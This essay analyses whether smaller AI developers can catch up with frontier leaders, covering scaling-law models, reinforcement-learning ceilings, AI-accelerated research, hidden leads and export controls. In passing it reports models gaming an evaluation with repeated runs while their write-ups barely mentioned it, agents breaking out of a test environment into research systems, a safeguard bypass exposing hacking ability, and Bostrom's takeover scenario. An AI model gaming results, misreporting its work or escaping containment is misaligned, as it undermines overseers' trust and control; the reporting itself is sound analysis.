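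The formula also helps show how far followers can catch up through cheaper training alone. In 2025 Anthropic spent about 11 times as much per month as Z.ai on computing for research and training, which by the formula would put Z.ai about 1.8 years behind. But at the end of that year, the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that followers also catch up in other ways, such as distillation.

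Pilz and colleagues concluded that when a new capability first appears, the biggest spender may have no competitors, and smaller companies may have to specialise in areas the leaders neglect. Relaxing the model's assumptions makes the leaders' advantage larger, because their budgets have grown faster than other companies', they keep some methods secret, and several of them or their partners design their own chips. The model therefore supports the modest version of the view, that capabilities spread, but gives no reason to expect the leaders to lose their advantage.

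### Performance ceilings

The leaders do lose their advantage when performance can't usefully improve any further. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and no one can now build a much better one at any price. The leader then stops gaining from the performance effect, while everyone else still gains from the access effect. If Y were the highest useful level in the example, A would gain nothing after step 2, B would catch up at step 3 and C at step 4.

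Pilz and colleagues distinguish technical ceilings, where a program has learned all it can from the data, from practical ones, where further improvement is possible but no longer useful. For example, a voice control that only has to recognise 20 commands does not become more useful when it learns rare words. Practical ceilings are probably much more common, and they depend on the customer. A model that is good enough to summarise emails may be far from good enough for research in chemistry.

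Leading companies can keep their position when AI ability reaches a ceiling if customers find it hard to switch, or if the competition is zero-sum, so that one side's gain is the other's loss. In zero-sum competition, a small advantage can be worth as much as a large one. For example, a slightly faster trading program can take nearly all the profit from a slower one, and a slightly better legal argument can win the whole case.

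A single method of building models can also reach a ceiling. In early 2025, after press reports that the leading companies were disappointed by their latest large pre-training runs, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) described what would happen if pre-training had reached its limit. The leaders would need fewer chips, chips would become cheaper, and many newcomers would build models as good as pre-training alone could produce. Some of the leaders' researchers would leave to start their own companies.

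Caputo also thought a new form of scaling could give the advantage back to the companies with the most chips. That is closer to what happened, since the leaders found new uses for their chips in reasoning models and kept adding chips.

### Why the gap might widen and then shrink

The bolder version of the view assumes only that returns diminish fast enough, not that anyone has already reached a ceiling. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a leader whose spending grows exponentially with a developer whose budget never grows. It calls the second developer's models "meek", after the biblical line that the title adapts.

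They measure performance by loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. Lower is better. Researchers have found that loss falls with training compute C in a regular way, known as a scaling law. Gundlach and colleagues use this one:

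loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of computing power can reduce a language model's prediction error below 1.7, because human writing is never fully predictable. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 per cent of the error above 1.7, so the first increase removes much more than the fifth, although the fifth takes 10,000 times as much compute.

Three growth factors drive the model:

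- Chips deliver 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year.
- Better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much each year.
- The leader's spending on training grows 3.57 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues get this by dividing the fivefold yearly growth in the compute of the largest models from 2010 to 2022 by the 1.4 for chips.

The follower benefits from the first two, so its effective compute (the number of operations, adjusted for better algorithms) grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.9 times a year. The leader benefits from all three, and its effective compute grows 14 times a year. If both start with compute C₀, and A and α stand for the 1070 and the 0.155 in the scaling law, the gap in loss after t years is

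gap = A × (3.9^t × C₀)^(−α) − A × (14^t × C₀)^(−α)

Gundlach and colleagues start both developers at $1,000, which they take to buy about 10^20 operations. The formula then gives these values:

| Years | Leader's spending compared with the follower's | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | 70 times | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 times | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 |
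| 20 | 110 billion times | 0.01 |

A gap of 0.20 means that the leader's model typically gives the right token a probability about 22 per cent higher than the follower's model does. After ten years the difference is about 9 per cent, even though the leader is spending 340,000 times as much. The gap widens at first because the leader's loss falls quickly. It narrows later because the leader's loss has almost no room left to fall, while the follower's is still falling.

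To find the turning point, Gundlach and colleagues set the derivative of the gap to zero. Writing g_h for the growth factor of chips, g_a for algorithms and g_i for the leader's spending, they get

turning point = 1 ÷ (α × ln g_i) × ln[ln(g_h × g_a × g_i) ÷ ln(g_h × g_a)]

With their main values this is

1 ÷ (0.155 × 1.273) × ln(2.639 ÷ 1.366) = 5.07 × 0.658 ≈ 3.3 years

The timing of the turning point depends much more on the scaling law's exponent than on the growth rates. If the leader's spending grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, the rate that Cottier and colleagues found, the turning point comes after 3.6 years. An older scaling law from 2020 has an exponent of 0.057, so each tenfold increase in compute removes only 12 per cent of the reducible loss. With that exponent, the turning point comes after about nine years, which Gundlach and colleagues round to ten.

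The formula does not include the starting budget. It measures time from when the follower's budget was enough for a leading model, so the argument applies to companies as well as to someone with $1,000. A company that had spent $40 million on each training run since GPT-4 came out in March 2023 would have been furthest behind in mid-2026 under the newer exponent, but would not reach that point until 2032 under the older one. That range is too wide for us to determine from the formula whether today's followers should already be gaining on the leaders.

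Two of the assumptions do not fit real companies, and correcting them changes the gap in opposite directions. First, serious followers also raise their budgets. If the follower doubles its spending every year, the gap peaks at 0.08 instead of 0.20. Second, followers do not get all of the leaders' methods. Mertens and colleagues found an even split between shared and private improvements. If the follower therefore gets only half of the algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale, its effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year. The gap peaks at 0.34 after four years and is still 0.21 after ten.

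The leader's spending cannot grow at this rate for long either. After 20 years, its training run would cost more than $100 trillion, about as much as the world produces in a year. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap changes little if investment stops growing after five years.

The gap in loss can also shrink while the lag in years grows. In the main model, the follower's effective compute grows about half as fast as the leader's on a logarithmic scale. After ten years the follower can build what the leader had after 5.2 years, so it is 4.8 years behind, and after 20 years it is 9.6 years behind. By then the leader's last ten years of work have hardly reduced its loss, so the lag puts the follower at little disadvantage, at least if loss is what matters.

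Gundlach and colleagues looked for the pattern in real data and called the data inconclusive. On the MMLU-Pro test, the scores of the best model overall and the best model costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had moved much closer together. When they compared models by number of parameters, a rough guide to training compute, the gap seemed to stay the same or grow.

### Which gaps close

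*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a small difference in loss means a small difference in what a model can do. It limits the original claim, which three of its five authors had made a year earlier, by showing that the gap closes on some measures and grows without end on others, even when both measures describe the same models.

If the follower's effective compute grows by a factor a each year and the leader's by a larger factor b, whether the performance gap closes depends on how the measure of performance grows with compute C.

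If the measure has a maximum, both companies approach it and the gap goes to zero. Test scores behave like this.

If the measure has no maximum and grows like log C, the gap after t years is t × log(b ÷ a), which grows without limit.

Fogelson and colleagues prove that, apart from some irregular cases, the gap on an unbounded measure closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of training compute. If the measure is log log C itself, the gap settles at a constant, log(log b ÷ log a). Log log C grows extremely slowly, rising only from 1.3 to 1.6 (in base 10) when compute rises from 10^20 to 10^40 operations. The unbounded measures that researchers commonly use grow much faster.

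Fogelson and colleagues illustrate both kinds of measure with data from METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI models can complete. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The time horizon has no maximum, while the success rate on tasks of a fixed length cannot exceed 100 per cent.

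Fogelson and colleagues let the leader's horizon double every seven months, as METR had found. The follower starts level with the leader at GPT-4 and moves along the same path at 55 per cent of the speed, because its budget stays fixed. They describe the result as a stylised estimate and not a forecast. Their formulas give these figures:

| Years after GPT-4 | Leader's time horizon | Follower's time horizon | Leader's success on four-hour tasks | Follower's success on four-hour tasks |
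|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38 hours | 2.6 hours | 87% | 41% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.9% | 92% |
| 15 | 5.4 million hours | 1,750 hours | almost 100% | 99.5% |

Over ten years, the gap between the leader and the follower on four-hour tasks falls from 46 percentage points to less than one. In the same period, the leader's time horizon grows from about 15 times the follower's to about 3,000 times.

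The two measures differ so much because a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long task. If a model makes a mistake in 1 per cent of its steps, and one mistake ruins the task, it has an even chance of getting through 69 steps. A second model that makes a mistake in 0.1 per cent of its steps has an even chance of getting through 693. The difference per step is less than one percentage point, but the second model can do tasks ten times as long.

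In chess, too, a program on a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so the most powerful computer no longer has an advantage for someone who only wants to beat humans. It could still win almost every game against the phone.

A follower's prospects therefore depend on which measure its customers care about. A firm that wants reliable help with four-hour jobs will eventually have many suppliers to choose from, while one that wants to hand over a research project lasting several years may have only one or two. Fogelson and colleagues expect some parts of the economy to have many suppliers and others to have few, but they do not try to estimate the proportions.

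They also point out that even gaps that eventually close widen first. On four-hour tasks, the follower in their example is still far behind after five years, a very long time in this industry, so a proof that the gap eventually closes is little help to a company that could run out of money next year.

### What reinforcement learning changes

The "meek models" argument is about models that predict human text. Gundlach and colleagues say these models converge because predicting what people write requires a limited set of abilities, so all models are approaching the same fixed target. Reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good results, has no such target. A model can learn from its own attempts and become better than any human at a task. Gundlach and colleagues were unsure whether their argument would still hold for reinforcement learning.

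One large study does find a limit. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to measure how performance on mathematics problems grows with the compute spent on reinforcement learning. An S-shaped curve fitted their results well:

performance = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ compute)^B)

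The midpoint is the amount of compute that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In the largest experiment, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of a run correctly predicted the next 50,000.

Khatri and colleagues found that the ceiling in reinforcement learning depends on how a company does the training. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52 to 61 per cent of problems solved, and larger models also had higher ceilings. Followers would catch up here as well if every company faced the same ceiling, but a follower that does not know the best method could stay behind however much it spends. That would make secret methods more valuable in reinforcement learning than they seem to be in pre-training, although Khatri and colleagues published theirs.

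The existence of a ceiling is also limited evidence that the models have stopped improving. Khatri and colleagues measured the share of problems that the model solved, which can't exceed 100%, so any curve on that scale has to flatten eventually. The models might still be improving in ways that would show up on harder problems.

More recently, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the S-shaped curve against a straight line, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, they trained two copies of an open-weight model, one on mathematics and one on a mixture of mathematics and programming. Over the first 200 steps, the two curves fitted the results about equally well. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, to see which curve predicted the later results better. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the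 straight line, while the mixed run flattened as the S-shaped curve predicted.

If the underlying ability followed the straight line, which grows like log C, the leaders' advantage over followers would grow without end, while under a common ceiling it would disappear. Two runs on a fairly small model, one supporting each possibility, cannot settle the question.

Reinforcement learning also does not let a company skip the expensive pre-training stage. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* using chess, where they could repeat the whole process many times. They pre-trained small language models on human games and then used reinforcement learning to improve them on chess puzzles. A model's loss after pre-training predicted how well it would do after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models with more pre-training also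 improved faster for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a language model trained on mathematical text.

If this holds for large models, a leader with a better base model gets more out of every dollar it spends on reinforcement learning. The best split between pre-training and reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the budget. For one of the small chess models, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as total compute increased. A follower with little money should therefore put most of it into pre-training, unless it can start from someone else's open-weight model.

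Reinforcement learning was cheap when followers first copied it. DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours of it for R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, according to Khatri and colleagues. Those chip-hours would cost $200,000 at $2 each, and they were less than 4 per cent of the compute DeepSeek had used for pre-training. The leaders were already increasing the compute they spent on reinforcement learning, and OpenAI used more than ten times as much for o3 as for o1.

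The access effect probably applies to reinforcement learning as well. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, the data are thin, but developers have probably become much more efficient at this training since o1 and o3. A company matching o3 today should therefore need far less compute than OpenAI did, even as the cost of staying ahead rises.

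## The view that a short lead can be enough

On a third view, the leading company could use a lead of months to make itself impossible to catch. A follower that was always six months behind might then be too late, and it would matter little how many others later reached the leader's old level.

### Bostrom and Hanson

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, set out the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to let one project take complete control of the world. Whether a project gains this advantage depends on how long its lead is compared with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In earlier races, such as those for nuclear weapons and satellites, the second country usually followed the first by a few months to a few years. Several projects will go through the change in AI together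 if it takes decades, but the leader will probably finish before the next project has begun if it takes days.

Bostrom's case for a fast change rests on a simple relationship:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people do the research, this effort grows slowly. Once the system does most of the research itself, each improvement adds to the effort available for the next, so progress speeds up unless recalcitrance rises just as fast.

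The economist Robin Hanson replied the same year in an essay, *I Still Don't Get Foom* ("foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself explosively). He argued that ability comes from many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, which people across the economy develop. Any one project makes only a few of them and buys or copies the rest. To pull far ahead of everyone else, it would have to improve its own tools faster than the rest of the world improves all of theirs, and Hanson saw no good precedent for that.

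Reasoning models spread from OpenAI to DeepSeek within months, which supports Hanson's argument about sharing. His picture of one small project against the world now looks less accurate, since OpenAI and Anthropic alone use a sizeable share of the world's AI computing power.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Today's supporters of the view expect AI to speed up AI research inside the leading company first, and their argument does not require the change to happen within days. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company whose competitors are three to nine months behind. It measures the company's speed with a multiplier. At 1.5, the company makes as much progress in one week as it would make in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 50 by September 2027, when three months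 of work equal more than twelve years at the ordinary pace. *When AI starts writing itself*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, gives the commercial version of the argument, in which companies stand to gain a decisive advantage by automating first.

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect of a smaller speed-up. A leader is three months ahead of a follower when the leader's research becomes three times as fast. The table gives progress in months of ordinary work from the follower's starting point.

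| Months since the leader's speed-up | Leader | Follower that never speeds up | Follower that speeds up after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 21 | 6 | 12 |
| 12 | 39 | 12 | 30 |

After three months, the leader is nine months ahead. If the follower never gets the same speed-up, the gap reaches 27 months by the end of the year and keeps growing.

If the follower does get it after three months, the gap stays at nine months of ordinary work. But the follower now does nine months of ordinary work in three, so it reaches each level three months after the leader, the same lag as at the start. For a speed-up s that the follower gets after a delay of d months, and once both are running at the higher speed,

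gap in ordinary work = starting lead + (s − 1) × d

lag in calendar time = gap ÷ s

A follower that can buy equally good AI after one month ends up five months of ordinary work behind, and its lag shrinks to under two months. One that can buy it only after a year ends up nine months behind in calendar time.

A follower that has to build the AI for itself gets each speed-up when it reaches the level at which the leader got it, so it stays three months behind however fast both companies go. But if both are moving at ten times the ordinary pace, a three-month lag equals two and a half years of ordinary progress. The view therefore depends on whether the leader can use such a gap to do something the follower cannot undo three months later, such as breaking into the follower's computers, buying up the supply of chips or winning a government's protection.

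Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has studied whether research could keep accelerating without more chips. Its 2025 papers use a number r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles once. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, so that doubling their efficiency doubles the research effort. Then

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r − 1)

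At r = 1.2, Forethought's central estimate, each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the one before, so progress accelerates. Progress slows if r is 0.8, because each doubling then takes 19 per cent more time. Forethought's range for r includes values above and below 1. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden nevertheless estimate about a 60 per cent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

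Researchers also need chips to run their experiments, and this can reverse the result. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher:

research speed-up = (growth in research labour)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

If the number of chips stays fixed and doubling the labour raises research speed only by a factor of 2^0.55, then at r = 1.2 each doubling takes 22 per cent longer than the last. Progress would accelerate only if r exceeded about 1.8. Below that, the leader's speed would depend on how fast it adds chips, as in the view that only a few companies can stay at the front. But the exponents are one researcher's estimates, and the result is sensitive to them.

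### How much faster the leaders work

The leading companies have begun to publish figures about their own research. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models had written more than 80 per cent of the code it was adding to its software, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, made them about four times as productive. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

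Kwa worked out what the extra code might be worth. If coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI does nothing for the other half, then

increase in a researcher's output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most. If AI also uses more lines to do the same job, the figure could fall to about 2. If computing power is held constant, an estimate of 2.5 gives an overall speed-up of about 1.7 under Greenblatt's formula. That is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI had fallen "well short of" doubling its overall pace. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

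After three months at a speed-up of 1.7, the leader in the illustration would be five months ahead instead of nine. An overall speed-up of three would require researchers to be more than seven times as productive.

Even five months is an overestimate, because the calculation compares Anthropic with a company that uses no AI, and Anthropic's competitors use AI too. The relevant difference is between the leader's best model and the best one a follower can get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment on that difference. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a training program run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. If that held for all research labour, it would mean an overall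 speed-up of about 1.4, and the illustration's three-month lead would grow to about four months after three months. One well-defined programming task is a weak basis for such a calculation, but the result puts the likely effect of being one model behind well below the factor of three.

OpenAI reports a similar change in how people work. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. By mid-August its research division was using 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for every human working day. But a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still chose the priorities. OpenAI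 also warned that computing power could limit progress more as other obstacles disappear.

Neither company has published a measure of how much faster its models get better as a result.

### Can AI find new methods?

Whether a short lead is enough depends largely on whether AI can do the part of research that people still do. Epoch AI tested this by asking models to rediscover a recent invention they had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, which gave 3,000 chip-hours each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a better method of post-training. The benchmark was a method published by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models had no internet access, so they could not look it up.

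GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement. By a more generous count, Sol achieved 35 per cent, but its method made training much slower. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and their write-ups contained little or no mention of this. A company using them would have to check every result, which would take up some of the time they save.

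Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, did not match the human method, even though they had probably seen it in their training data. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks. AI cannot yet reliably turn a leader's published paper into a working copy, so followers still need skilled people to do it.

Another test, in July, gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the AI as Normal Technology article on the test, points out that the more encouraging tests use narrow tasks on which success is easy to check.

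Anthropic's best results come from tasks of that kind. Each time it releases a model, it asks the model to speed up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Anthropic also gave agents an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and $18,000 of computing power. That result is better than Epoch AI's test would suggest. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

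A third experiment at Anthropic tested models' judgement by having them suggest the next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. On a separate set of moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's choice only about 20 per cent of the time.

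If AI research becomes automated, having a slightly better model could matter a lot. Prime Intellect, an AI company, found that Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. None of the models found a fundamentally new method. For now, AI gives the leader faster engineering, but most new ideas still come from people, who can change employers.

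### Leads that outsiders cannot see

A company can use a model in its own research for months before anyone else knows how good it is. METR had recorded its findings on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 by September 23, almost seven weeks before it published them on November 9. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. Comparing public models can therefore understate the leader's advantage.

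Mythos Preview is the best-known example of a model that a company held back. Anthropic's staff were using it by March 2026. In April the company announced it but kept it from the public, citing its ability to find and exploit software flaws. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems first. Within weeks the model had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

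The lead in hacking ability was short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public that same month. Britain's AI Security Institute rated GPT-5.5 the best model in the world on individual hacking tasks, and it seemed only slightly worse than Mythos at carrying out a whole attack, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI relied on safeguards that block suspicious requests from ordinary users. Anthropic followed on June 9 with Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, with its own safeguards.

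Open-weight models took longer. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports a joint British and American government test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 from July. On a simulated company network where a full break-in took 32 steps, Kimi K3 completed 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. On 41 known flaws in a widely used piece of browser software, it never gained full control, while the best closed models averaged 20 successes. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less out of them.

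Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by October the best open-weight model was about as capable in cybersecurity as the top closed models had been six to seven months earlier. With the same lag, open-weight models would reach the level of Mythos Preview in October or November.

Another leading company needed weeks to catch up, and the makers of open-weight models needed about half a year. Neither lag gave Anthropic lasting control. But the case also shows that a short lead can have permanent effects, because repaired flaws stay repaired. An attacker with the same lead could have stolen secrets or installed backdoors in important systems, and a rival catching up a month later would not have undone that.

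The leading companies do not treat their position as safe. Anthropic wrote that one company pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is". In July, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, after its agents broke out of a test environment and compromised its research systems. Later restrictions reduced the computing power for its strongest model, but much of that power went to other models, so a partial pause may delay a company by less than the length of the pause.

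### When a government decides who may use the best models

Governments can also lengthen or shorten a lead. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration imposed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, with a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before most of it took effect.

On June 12, 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the Commerce Department used older powers to order Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The rule also covered foreigners living in the United States. The reported trigger was a way around the safeguards that exposed the models' full hacking ability. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. On June 26 the department exempted certain partners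 and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule for Mythos. That day, with Fable 5 still unavailable, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to "trusted partners", as Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. Anthropic restored foreign access to Fable on July 1, with tighter safeguards.

Lawyers cited by Woodward and Rogoyski say the United States had never before enforced export controls against the use of a running model. An executive order the same month set up a standing government review of frontier models before release.

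Such limits could lengthen a lead. Foreign followers would have to do their research with older models and could not train their own on the outputs of the newest ones. A review before release also delays outsiders' access while the company keeps using the model, unless the rules also cover internal use. Both measures increase the delay d in the illustration.

But the June order also hurt the leader. For two weeks it covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, and customers abroad learned that they could lose a service overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States could deny others GPS, and Europe and China built their own systems while Russia revived its old one. American export limits on strong encryption in the 1990s failed because the knowledge spread through publications and free software. Governments have the same difficulty with open-weight models,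 which users can keep running after any ban. But China could stop its companies from publishing new ones, and countries that rely on them as a backup would then need another.

### What would settle the matter

The view requires one company to speed up well before the others, so faster progress across the whole field would not prove it right. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which several companies had by then. The clearest sign that the view is right would be a growing gap in ability between companies with similar numbers of chips, beginning when one of them automates much of its research.

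The two most useful numbers to know would be the speed-up of the whole research process, s, and the delay before a follower gets the same speed-up, d. Lines of code and hours of agents' work measure neither. A company could estimate s by giving some of its teams only last year's models and comparing the results after several months. This would be a larger version of METR's experiment. To estimate d, outsiders would need to know when each company first had a model that could do a given piece of research, even if it never released that model.

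Companies have reasons to keep this information to themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more inside information than the public figures, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to take out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, followers could use the know-how quickly once they obtained it, much as Hanson argued, and secrecy helps keep the leader ahead. Outside testing is also becoming less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure as they improve.

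It will be easier to tell whether a short lead is enough if a company fully automates its research. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could do this. Google says Gemini 4 Argon has not reached the company's thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research, and the forecasting company FutureSearch gives a roughly 30 per cent chance that Google will report crossing one by late 2027. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, whether its lead is enough will depend largely on how many months its competitors need to build their own and how much OpenAI's system achieves in the meantime.

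## How many capable companies there are and how many are forecast

The three views differ on how many companies will be able to build leading models. Even for today, published counts range from three to 72. Some people count every project that aims to build general AI, some count companies whose models score well on tests, and others count models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

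### Projects that set out to build AGI

In 2017 Seth Baum, the director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, searched research papers, conference proceedings, company websites and news articles for every project trying to build AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* lists the 45 he found, in 30 countries. Baum and two colleagues repeated the search, and the *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* lists 72 in 37 countries.

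Most of that increase came from better searching. The second time, the researchers also used databases of start-ups and of published code, and took suggestions from readers. They concluded that 70 projects had been active in 2017. By 2020, 13 of those had stopped and 15 new ones had started.

Most of these projects never came near the frontier. Anyone can announce that they are building AGI, and many of the projects were university groups or very small companies. The largest had more than 100 times as many people as the smallest. In 2017 the three biggest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, an academic programme run from Lausanne, and only DeepMind and OpenAI later built leading models. Most of the others could not afford serious experiments because of the rising demand for chips that Sutskever described that year.

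The surveys were also a poor guide to which companies would come next. Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did not exist in 2020. All six Chinese projects in the 2017 survey were small, although Baum pointed out that some belonged to large organisations that could expand them quickly.

### Companies whose models get the results

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines several tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. In early June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model above 50. By mid-July, Z.ai, SpaceXAI, Meta and Moonshot AI had joined them, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Google was not among the six, but by November it was competing for first place.

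The firm also sometimes changes the tests. On a later version of the index, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 50, down from 60, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model above 50. The count of companies had gone from two to six and back to two while everyone's models were improving.

A gap measured in time is less sensitive to such changes. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap for open-weight models using the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed to compare models released years apart. The index uses item response theory, a method from exam scoring that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together.

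On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level Anthropic had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo had 323, which Anthropic had reached 177 days earlier. The table also includes the other companies that can be placed, based on less exact evidence.

| Company | Country | Best current model | Distance from the public frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
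| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 | none |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra | within about 3 months |
| Google | United States | Gemini 4 Neon | within about 3 months |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 3 months |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo | about 6 months |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark 1.3 or Muse Wonder 1.0 | about 6 months |
| SpaceXAI | United States | Grok 4.7 | within about 12 months |
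| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | within about 12 months |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | probably within 12 months |

GPT-6.2 Astra took second place on the Intelligence Index in November, so it scored at least as well as Anthropic's September 1 model. The evidence for Google's place is a commentator's description of the field rather than a dated score. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, and Fable 5, from June.

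The evidence for SpaceXAI and Z.ai is less direct. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index when it came out in November 2025. By July 2026, SpaceXAI and Z.ai had both passed 50 on the Intelligence Index but no Google model had, which suggests that both companies were already past the November 2025 frontier. Both have since released newer models. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May, almost matched Gemini 3 Pro on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its successor is Qwen 3.8 Max.

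About four companies count as capable if they can be up to three months behind, six if they can be up to six months behind, and at least nine if they can be up to twelve. A strict 90-day limit would exclude Moonshot AI and leave only the three American leaders. Moonshot AI was 64 days behind when it published Kimi's weights on November 4, and the gap has grown since then only because a month has passed.

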